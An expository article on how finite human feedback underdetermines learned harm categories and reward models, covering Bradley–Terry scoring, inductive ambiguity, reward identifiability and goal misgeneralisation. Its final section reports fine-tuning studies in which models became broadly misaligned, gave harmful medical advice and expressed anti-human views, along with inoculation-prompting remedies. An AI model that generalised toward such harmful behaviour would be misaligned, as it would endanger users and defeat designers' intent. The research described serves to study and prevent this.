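# Recording several generalisations of a learned preference or harm concept

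## Terms and a small example of a harm category

Machine-learning systems often learn what people prefer, or what counts as harm, from examples that people have judged. The examples are finite, and the system will later encounter situations that nobody judged. Usually several concepts fit all the examples but give different answers in the new situations. A designer can let the training method select one of these concepts without reporting the choice, or can record several so that their differences stay visible. Methods for recording several concepts come from machine learning, logic, statistics and decision theory. These fields use different vocabularies, so this section first defines a few shared terms.

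A *case* is something to be judged, such as a request to a chatbot, a reply, or an outcome in the world. *Feedback* is the finite set of human judgements from which a system learns a concept. These judgements can be labels like "harmful", comparisons between two replies, or written rules. A *generalisation* is a rule that gives a verdict on every case, including those the feedback never covered. It is *admissible* if it fits the feedback and every other stated constraint. The *candidate set* is the set of admissible generalisations that a system keeps on record. The *disagreement region* is the set of cases on which at least two of these generalisations give different verdicts.

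*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method choose one generalisation over another when both fit the examples. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for such a choice "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted by Gordon and desJardins). The word is not pejorative here. A learner that relied only on consistency could not choose among rules that all fit the examples, so it could not classify a case on which those rules differ.

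### Reward models

For language models, much of the feedback consists of comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the practical reason: a rater may have no idea whether a reply deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 and still choose confidently between two replies. A *reward model* is a trained model that gives each output a score meant to reflect human preference, and the standard link between its scores and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

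$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bases the formula on the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. The score is the logarithm of that strength. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

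Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. So comparisons alone can teach a model that one reply is worse than another, but not the score at which a reply starts to count as harmful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, and choices are independent of one another and of who the rater is. It warns that real data often violate these assumptions.

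### Two labels and four rules

Suppose a chatbot has to decide which requests are harmful, and each request has two yes/no features. I is 1 if the request involves physical injury, and N is 1 if someone affected did not consent. The feedback labels a request for help tampering with a neighbour's ladder, which has (I, N) = (1, 1), as harmful and a request for a recipe, which has (0, 0), as harmless.

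Four cases with two possible verdicts each give 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The labels fix two of the four verdicts, which leaves 2² = 4 rules consistent with them.

| Rule: a case is harmful if there is... | Ladder (1,1) | Recipe (0,0) | Stunt (1,0) | Post (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: injury | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmless |
| N: lack of consent | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmful |
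| I-and-N: both | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| I-or-N: at least one | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmful |

The reader wants to perform the risky stunt himself, so there may be injury, but nobody affected has refused. The post mocks a private person who did not agree to it and suffers no physical injury. These two cases make up the disagreement region, and the table includes every possible pair of verdicts on them. Each of the four rules is a recognisable view of what harm is.

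A written constraint can shrink the set without any new label. If the designers state that adults may take physical risks upon themselves, I and I-or-N drop out, but N and I-and-N still classify the post differently. Other constraints eliminate nothing because all four rules already satisfy them, such as the principle that adding an injury or removing consent never makes a harmful case harmless. Inductive bias might also narrow the set. A learner that prefers rules with fewer features would discard I-and-N and I-or-N, but would need some other basis to choose between I and N.

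The same gap appears in reward models. Suppose a rater prefers the reply that helps with the recipe to the reply that helps with the ladder. One model subtracts 3 points for injury and nothing for lack of consent, a second does the reverse, and a third subtracts 1.5 for each. All three score the recipe 3 points above the ladder and predict the rater's choice with probability 0.95, so this comparison gives no reason to favour any of them. But their probabilities that the same rater would prefer helping with the stunt to helping with the post are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.5. The third model's weights are as definite as those of the other two, so its 0.5 is not a sign of caution.

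### Four reasons why a case stays open

The table shows that the stunt and the post are open, but it doesn't show why, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The simplest reason is missing data. People may have a settled view about the stunt that nobody has asked them for. More labels fully solve this problem, since a label on the stunt cuts the candidate set from four rules to two, and adding a label on the post leaves one.

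A case can also be open because a word has several meanings. "Harm" may mean bodily damage, or it may mean a wrong done to someone against their will. The stunt is a harm only in the bodily sense, and the post only in the sense of a wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness*, the mark of ambiguity is that the speaker can resolve it without leaving literal usage. Someone who speaks of a "child", for example, can say whether she meant any offspring or only a young one. Asking the person who wrote the instruction which sense they meant may therefore settle as much as many labels would. Labels also help if the raters use the intended sense, but if half of them have bodily damage in mind and half have wrongs, extra labels only add to the contradiction.

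Vagueness is harder to handle. The example treats injury as a yes/no feature, but real injuries range from a bruise to a broken neck, and somewhere in that range they become serious enough to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method of inquiry could decide, from absolute ones, which no method could. If someone can't tell by looking whether a boy is obese, calculating his body mass index may decide it, but no measurement will reveal the smallest number of grains that makes a heap. More labels, or better informed ones, can help with relative borderline cases. A designer can still draw a line in an absolute case, but that is a decision to use a sharper concept, and collecting more labels can't show that the line is correct.

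The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the precise readings are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the two meanings of "bat" are far apart. The two cases still differ in practice, because a speaker who said "bat" had one of the meanings in mind and can report it, while a speaker who said "tall" usually never chose between 185 and 186 cm.

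Finally, people disagree about what is harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people in language model output, pairs of annotators judged 525 prompts with their replies and gave opposite verdicts on 143 (27.2%). They agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping and least on pity and erasure, which suggests that a case like the post would divide raters more than a case like the ladder. On the prompts alone, the study's four raters ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Much of that difference concerned severity, which comparisons between categories would not have shown.

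Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most in the middle-to-high part of the range. One prompt that divided people asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The researchers argue that the variation is more than noise, because people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, more educated people gave lower ones, and safety models predicted ratings better when adjusted to the individual rater. The raters' traits alone explain only about 2% of the variance, or 7% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explain 27%. Li and colleagues chose their prompts to over-represent borderline cases, so their data are good evidence that such disagreement exists but don't reliably show how often it arises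 in ordinary use.

Collecting more labels helps measure disagreement between raters but does not resolve it. With 100 ratings per prompt, the split can be estimated far better than with two. If each label identifies its rater, a system can learn a separate rule for each person or group, but someone still has to decide whose rule applies, and each rule may have its own missing data.

The four reasons can produce the same pattern of votes in a dataset. A 60–40 split on the post might come from two senses of "harm", a vague threshold for mockery, or a moral dispute. The vote count doesn't show which, but follow-up questions sometimes do. Asking what a rater meant by "harm" exposes ambiguity. Asking the same rater about the same case twice may expose vagueness, because people judge borderline cases inconsistently as well as disagreeing with each other about them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive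 Science illustrates both with the question of whether an elevator is a vehicle.

### The tank story and inductive ambiguity

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend, writers have often introduced this problem with a story about tanks. In the story, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden in a wood. The network sorts the photographs perfectly, even those held back from training, but fails on new ones. Someone notices that every picture with a tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of empty woods on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

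The tank incident probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, going back to the early 1990s. They contradict one another about the weather, the tanks and the flaw in the photographs. It traces the likely origin to a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The story kept changing in the alignment literature. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) both cite a 1992 version by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, in which the tanks stand in the sun. But Soares puts the tanks under cloud, and in the version by Taylor and colleagues, the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones.

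This failure is easy to produce. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days and trained a modern image classifier on them. It separated the training pictures perfectly but did badly on pictures where brightness was less closely tied to the label. Their algorithm then found a second hypothesis that also explained the labels, and identified the pictures on which the two hypotheses disagreed most. They published no technical details with the demonstration, so it is better evidence of the problem than of how well their remedy works.

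Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, named the problem *inductive ambiguity* in an article on the explanatory website Arbital. An inductive ambiguity exists when more than one fairly simple concept fits the data, even if one is much simpler than the rest. The task is to find out which one the user intended. Yudkowsky doubted that this was the same as ordinary query learning, in which a system asks a person to label selected cases so as to locate a concept's boundary with few questions. The tank classifier would probably learn brightness first, because it is a very simple concept. It might then query the user about meaningless fields of pixels at intermediate brightness. The confused user would answer "not a tank" each time, and the system would learn a more precise boundary for the wrong concept, counting only very bright pictures as tanks.

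A learner can make the same mistake in the harm example. If it has settled on I, it could ask about tampered ladders that cause a bruise, a sprain and a fracture, and learn precisely how much injury raters tolerate, without ever seeing a case that separates I from N. Yudkowsky wanted a system that notices when another plausible idea exists. However, his objection does not apply to every kind of query learning. Taylor and colleagues describe learners that keep a set of plausible hypotheses and choose questions to eliminate some of them. Such a learner would ask about an American tank on a sunny day, or about the stunt. The objection still applies to a learner whose set never contained the intended concept or has already lost it.

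Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the Arbital article that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two proposed classifications of an unfamiliar picture. He thinks the difficulty is mostly in motivating a system to respect people's preferences about when to ask, and much less in making it good at induction. This is persuasive for missing data and for many ambiguous words, where there is an answer to predict. It is less persuasive for the post if people are divided over it, because even a system that predicted perfectly what each person would say would still have to decide whose verdict to follow.

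Knowing what to ask is also difficult. Soares imagines training data in which happy people receive high ratings and pointless suffering receives low ones. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a system acting on it might build animatronic puppets. The system should notice that whether the figures had brains never varied in the data, and ask about it. But many trivial features never varied either. Soares describes a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another about elevation, and reaches the question about brains long after the programmers have lost interest. The number of possible rules grows quickly even in the harm example. Adding a third yes/no feature, such as whether the day is windy, gives eight cases and 256 rules, of which 64 fit the two labels.

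Taylor and colleagues listed *inductive ambiguity identification* first among eight research topics, taking the name from a 2014 research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Their goal is to train systems to detect cases whose classification the training data leave highly underdetermined, report them to users, and ask only when necessary. They note that disagreement among hypotheses is one way to represent such ambiguity, and that there may be others, such as a single probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. They also stress that much depends on having the right variables and on the set of hypotheses including the correct one. In the harm example, a nine-year-old who agrees to perform the stunt has the same features, (1,0), as an adult who does. Once a rater has labelled the adult's request harmless, every remaining rule classifies the child's request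 as harmless too, so no disagreement prompts the system to ask about it.

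## Why finite feedback does not fix a preference or a harm category

Adding a few thousand labels to the two in the harm example would help, but most cases would still have no label, so more than one rule could still fit. Raters may also never compare certain outputs with each other. Some changes to a reward don't affect any comparison, and people make mistakes in their feedback. Several of these problems would remain even with unlimited feedback.

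### Counting the rules that fit

In the harm example, two unlabelled cases left 2² = 4 fitting rules. With m unlabelled cases and no restriction on the rules, 2ᵐ rules fit, because a rule may give either verdict on each case. Each new label halves that number, but m is usually very large. Twenty yes/no features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible cases. After 10,000 labels on different cases, 1,038,576 cases remain unlabelled, and the number of fitting rules has more than 312,000 digits.

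These rules also split evenly on every open case. Each fitting rule that classifies the mocking post as harmful has exactly one counterpart that classifies it as harmless and agrees on every other case. If all the fitting rules counted equally, the post would therefore stay at 50–50 no matter how many other cases people had labelled. A system can learn about the post from other cases only if it has some reason, beyond the labels, to connect them.

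Restricting the class of rules does produce a verdict on the unlabelled post. Suppose the designers allow only I (harmful if there is injury) and N (harmful if consent is missing), and a rater then labels the stunt harmful. That label rules out N, and I classifies the post as harmless, although nobody has judged the post. If the designers had allowed all four rules, I-or-N would also have survived and the post would still be open. So the verdict on the post comes from the restriction. If no rule in a class fits the labels, the class is too narrow, but a class can also be too narrow when one of its rules fits every label so far.

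In a reward model, the choice of features acts as such a restriction. The model typically turns a prompt and reply into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the score from them, so two replies with the same features get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three replies whose features are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Raters as a group prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. A model that uses only the first feature must give the first and third replies equal scores, so it predicts an even split where the raters divide two to one. A model that uses both features can separate all three replies, but no scores fit, because score differences around a cycle always add up to zero and matching the raters' preferences would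 require them to add up to 3 log 2. Dong and colleagues show that, in general, richer features discard less information but can expose more cycles that no single score can fit.

### Changes to a reward that leave the feedback unchanged

In a Bradley–Terry model, a constant added to every score cancels out. Since raters usually compare two replies to the same prompt, each prompt x can even have its own constant b(x). With r(x, y) as the score of reply y to prompt x:

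$$[r(x,y)+b(x)]-[r(x,y')+b(x)] = r(x,y)-r(x,y')$$

Scores for different prompts therefore aren't comparable. Suppose that refusing scores 1 and helping scores −2 on the ladder prompt, while helping scores 1 and refusing scores −2 on the recipe prompt. Adding 4 to both ladder scores changes no predicted comparison between replies to the same prompt, but helping with the ladder now scores 2, more than helping with the recipe. A chatbot that picks the highest-scoring reply to each prompt behaves as before, but a filter that blocks every reply with a score below 0 now allows the helpful ladder reply it used to block.

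A similar freedom exists when a system learns a reward from behaviour that unfolds over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The usual model has an agent that takes action a in state s, moves to state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected discounted total. Now give each state an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward:

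$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This change is called *potential shaping*. The agent gains something for entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole path the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total reward of every path from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But the individual rewards may look entirely different. With a suitable potential, a step that originally had a negative reward can have a positive one.

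### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward *partially identifiable* when even unlimited data leave several rewards that fit. They then ask whether the remaining differences matter. Let f be the process that turns a reward into data, such as a person's choices, and let g be whatever someone wants to compute from the learned reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if

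$$f(R_1)=f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for all rewards R₁ and R₂. In words, any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result. The prompt constants pass this test if g picks the best reply to each prompt and fail it if g is the filter with a fixed threshold.

How much an agent's behaviour reveals about its reward depends on how the agent chooses. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent sometimes takes worse actions, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the actions' expected value falls. Skalse and Abate prove that such an agent's policy determines the reward up to two changes: potential shaping, and shifting reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither change affects the ranking of policies in the environment where the agent was observed, so the ambiguity is harmless there. A perfectly optimal agent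 reveals less. If it always takes the best of three options, an observer can't learn which of the other two is worse, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent's occasional mistakes would show this.

This guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. Suppose an adviser decides whether to help people with stunts, and 10% of the stunts end in injury. Refusing is worth 0. Two rewards explain the adviser's choices equally well:

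| | Safe landing | Injury | Value of helping at 10% injury | Value of helping at 50% injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | −4 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Reward B | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

When 10% of the stunts end in injury, a Boltzmann-rational adviser (with the usual scaling) helps 62% of the time under either reward, and a system that optimises either reward always helps, so the difference between the rewards is harmless. If half of the stunts end in injury, a system with reward A refuses, while a system with reward B helps even more readily because injury is the good outcome under B.

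Smaller changes can have the same effect. At an 11% chance of injury, A and B still both favour helping. But a reward of about 6.11 for a safe landing and −50 for an injury also gives 0.5 at 10%, and at 11% it gives about −0.06, so the system would refuse. The smaller the change in the environment, the larger the rewards needed to reverse the decision. Since the data don't limit the size of the rewards, Skalse and Abate can prove that if the probabilities of moving between states differ at all from those in training, some pairs of rewards that fit the data are at, or arbitrarily close to, the maximum distance apart in the new environment. Their distance measure tracks how much an agent could lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

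A change in the discount factor causes the same trouble, except where actions never affect what happens next. If someone learns a reward with discount factor γ and uses it with γ′, the potential terms no longer cancel. Besides −Φ(s₀), they leave

$$(\gamma-\gamma')\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(\gamma')^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

which depends on the states that the agent visits. A large enough potential can outweigh the true reward however close γ′ is to γ.

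These theorems concern the worst members of the candidate set. They don't show that a learner would pick the reward with −50 in it, and a learner biased toward values near zero would not. The good result then depends on this inductive bias, and the observed choices give no evidence that the bias is right.

### Comparisons that never link two groups

Even for a single prompt, comparisons can leave much of a preference undetermined. Suppose two replies give risky physical advice and two mock a private person. Raters compare the replies within each pair but never across pairs, and in each pair they choose the better reply with probability 0.73. Scores of 1 and 0 for the risky replies and 1 + c and c for the mocking ones fit these choices for every value of c. The model predicts that a rater would choose the worse risky reply over the better mocking one with probability 0.88 if c = −3 and 0.02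 if c = 3.

The comparisons form a graph in which each reply is a point and a line joins any two replies that raters have compared. If the graph has separate parts, adding the same amount to every score in one part doesn't affect any observed comparison. The prompt constants are an example, because raters don't compare replies to different prompts.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that even with unlimited data, and even if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, training is guaranteed to recover the right preference probabilities only for pairs that raters actually compare. They also measure how well the comparisons hold together. For two candidate score functions f and g, their *connectivity* is the smallest possible value of the ratio

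$$\frac{\text{average squared disagreement between } f \text{ and } g \text{ on the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ on the replies that matter later}}$$

If two score functions agree on every compared pair but rank later replies differently, the connectivity is zero. An upper bound on the error in score differences is inversely proportional to the connectivity. So a single comparison between a risky reply and a mocking one would in principle connect the two groups, but c would stay imprecise until there were many more such comparisons.

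A model can also connect the groups through shared features, without any direct comparison. If it scores replies by adding up weights for injury and lack of consent, what it learns about injury in one group carries over to the other. But this works only if the comparisons vary the features separately. The ladder and the recipe differ in both, so comparing them repeatedly reveals only the sum of the two weights. The three earlier reward models all fitted this pair because their weights had the same sum, though they divided it differently.

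To see whether connectivity matters in practice, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on replies from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. The HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets focus more on safety.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin between scores | Accuracy |
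|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

Of the four datasets, the two safety datasets have the lowest connectivity and accuracy, despite fairly large margins. But four is a small sample, and the dataset with the lowest connectivity doesn't have the lowest accuracy. The test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. The mathematical argument is stronger evidence than the table.

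### Feedback from people who make mistakes

So far the feedback has come from people who choose what they prefer more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They imagine an observer who already knows a person's policy π, which is what she would do in every situation, so watching her longer can't help. They describe her by a reward R, which is what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. The pair explains her policy if p(R) = π.

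Every possible reward can explain the policy π if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem, that whatever policy a system adopts in response, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

A planner that ignores what the person wants looks contrived, and the obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find three absurd explanations that are very short:

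- The person wants nothing, and her planner outputs π regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The three absurd pairs are short because each can be built from the simplest pair that explains π. A brief program can compute π by applying that pair's planner to its reward, and a few more lines turn π into any of the absurd pairs. Each is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most this small amount of added code.

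The same reasoning applies to the opposite of the true reward. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), since the two minus signs cancel. A person who wants to prevent harm and plans sensibly behaves exactly like a person who wants harm but plans as if they wanted the opposite, and the second description is barely longer than the first.

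The length of the addition depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest by far. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". They also believe that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on this claim, and is enough to show that simplicity can't settle the matter.

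*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem to two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. The choice between the theories makes no practical difference, but the choice between preferences does, because a system that tries to satisfy R and one that tries to satisfy −R will do opposite things.

Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that people tend to pick the reply they prefer, which excludes the possibility that raters want the opposite of everything they choose. A more realistic problem is that a single label can have several explanations. A rater who labels a dangerous stunt harmless may believe that adults are entitled to take risks, or she may underestimate the danger. A system should respect her label in the first case and probably warn her in the second. Asking her to label more stunts won't distinguish the two explanations if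 she makes the same mistake each time.

### Assumptions that restore a single answer

The prompt constants are the easiest ambiguity to remove. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward becomes unique if the reward of one reference action is known. A designer could give refusal a score of 0 on every prompt. If raters prefer helping with the recipe to refusing 95% of the time, helping then scores log(0.95/0.05), or about 3. A negative score means the reply is worse than a refusal. This method assumes that refusing is equally good on every prompt, but refusing to give a recipe is a nuisance, while refusing to help someone in an emergency may be dangerous. Any error in the reference score carries over to every other score for that prompt. The method also needs comparisons that link each reply to a refusal, directly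 or through other replies.

Observing the adviser in a second environment would be enough to tell rewards A and B apart. At a 50% injury risk, a Boltzmann-rational adviser helps 18% of the time under A and 92% under B, and the two environments together determine both unknown rewards. But this requires collecting choices about the more dangerous stunts and modelling the adviser's errors correctly in both environments. If the errors themselves are unknown, more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring the rewards also requires *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions, but no one can derive them from observed behaviour alone.

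*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a stronger assumption about errors can add. It considers people who are still learning what they like, such as a viewer trying different genres of film. An observer who assumes only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices eventually disappears can hope to learn which option is best, but not how good the others are. If the viewer's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the frequency of each choice reveals the differences in reward. The observer can then recover the actual values by also knowing their sum and how noisy the viewer's choices are.

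This precision depends on the Boltzmann pattern being accurate. Skalse and Abate find that a method based on the pattern still recovers the correct ranking of policies if its estimate of the person's noise is wrong, but not if the person departs from the pattern in any other way. To recover only the optimal policy, it's enough that the person takes the best action in each state more often than any other, and takes every action sometimes. But if the method assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities of moving between states, it can still infer a reward whose optimal policy differs from that of the person's true reward.

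## How trained models and written rules settle open cases

Many rules fit any realistic body of feedback, but a trained model outputs a judgement for every case it is given. Training must therefore settle the cases that the feedback leaves open, and the model's output doesn't show that other judgements would also have fit the feedback. Researchers can find out what training settled on by testing the model on cases where those rules imply different judgements.

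An early example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues reported training an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every such level, so the agent's training scores could not show which goal it had learned. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

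In CoinRun, both goals are easy to name, and a level with a misplaced coin immediately distinguishes them. One later remedy trains models to disagree about such levels. With language models, however, people may not think of the rule that training selects until they see the results.

### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* trains an already capable model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning a chat model to write insecure code also made it more likely to express anti-human views in unrelated conversations, an effect usually called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to study how models generalise. A dataset of bad medical advice fits both a narrow rule (give harmful answers about medicine) and a general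 one (give harmful answers about everything). The rules agree on medical questions, so the disagreement region is every other question. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that models would adopt the general rule.

After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on medical questions about 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't teach the model to limit its bad advice to medical questions. It still became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment disappeared when the researchers diluted the bad advice at a ratio of one to twelve, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

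They obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty based on *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero only when P and Q are the same. The researchers collected questions and answers from subjects other than medicine and penalised the fine-tuned model whenever its probabilities on this text differed from those of the original chat model. Training then minimised

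$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the average of −log p, with p the probability that the model gives to the bad medical text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a smaller λ, some models also gave no misaligned answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. Those models had learned the general rule in a form too weak to show in their answers.

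The researchers then compared the two solutions on the same medical data for three kinds of fine-tuning. One learns a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The other two use a smaller and a larger version of LoRA, which learns a compact adjustment to the model's weights.

They called a solution efficient if a small adjustment achieved a low loss. To measure this, they multiplied each adjustment by a range of factors and recorded the loss each time. The narrow solution usually needed a larger adjustment to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's. To measure stability, they mixed each adjustment x with a perpendicular random one, y:

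$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\,y$$

At ε = 0 the adjustment is unchanged, and larger values replace more of it with noise. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution in every kind of fine-tuning. The researchers then continued training models that had learned the narrow solution on the medical data, without the KL penalty. The models returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

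Surprisingly, a rule about everything fits medical answers better than a rule about medicine. One proposed explanation is that a model following the narrow rule must first recognise a medical question, and even rare failures add a lot to the loss. Suppose a narrow model recognises 95% of medical questions and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 when it does and 0.001 when it doesn't. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 6.91, or about 0.45. A general model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36, although it gives the bad answer a lower probability on average. But language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so such failures may be too rare to matter.

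The four rules in the harm example fitted the labels equally well. Of the two solutions here, the general one has a lower loss, so training tends to favour it. That preference depends on how easily the network can implement each rule. No training example contains evidence about how the model should answer questions outside medicine.

### Inoculation prompting

A different instruction in front of the same replies can also change what a model learns. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions with Spanish answers in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on ordinary prompts from another dataset. They repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example and tested the model without that instruction. This model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the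 training instruction was to capitalise instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

The explanation that Tan and colleagues propose is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If a Spanish reply has a probability of 0.001 without the instruction, its loss is 6.9, and training has to change the model a great deal. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.1 and there is little left to learn. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express the idea as a condition on the original model π₀. An instruction P accounts for an unwanted trait u in a reply y to a prompt x if

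$$\log \pi_0(y\mid x,P)-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)\approx\lambda\log c_u(x,y)$$

Here $c_u$ is a classifier's score for the trait, and λ is the strength of the effect. The instruction supplies the part of the preference that depends on u, and training supplies the rest.

Two further experiments by Tan and colleagues support this account. In one, an instruction that described the unwanted behaviour reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, while a similarly worded placebo that did not mention the behaviour had no such effect. In the other, they taught a model invented associations, such as that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on an association worked only after the model had learned it.

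The same technique prevents much of the broad generalisation that Soligo and colleagues studied. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One dataset contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it without the instruction also caused some misalignment, so removing harmful examples would not have prevented the effect.

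Inoculation does not erase the unwanted rule. A model inoculated against the effects of insecure code can still become broadly misaligned when it is later given an instruction describing it as a writer of insecure code. The designer must also name the unwanted trait before training. Similarly, the written constraint about adults and risk could remove two rules from the harm example only because someone had thought of the question.

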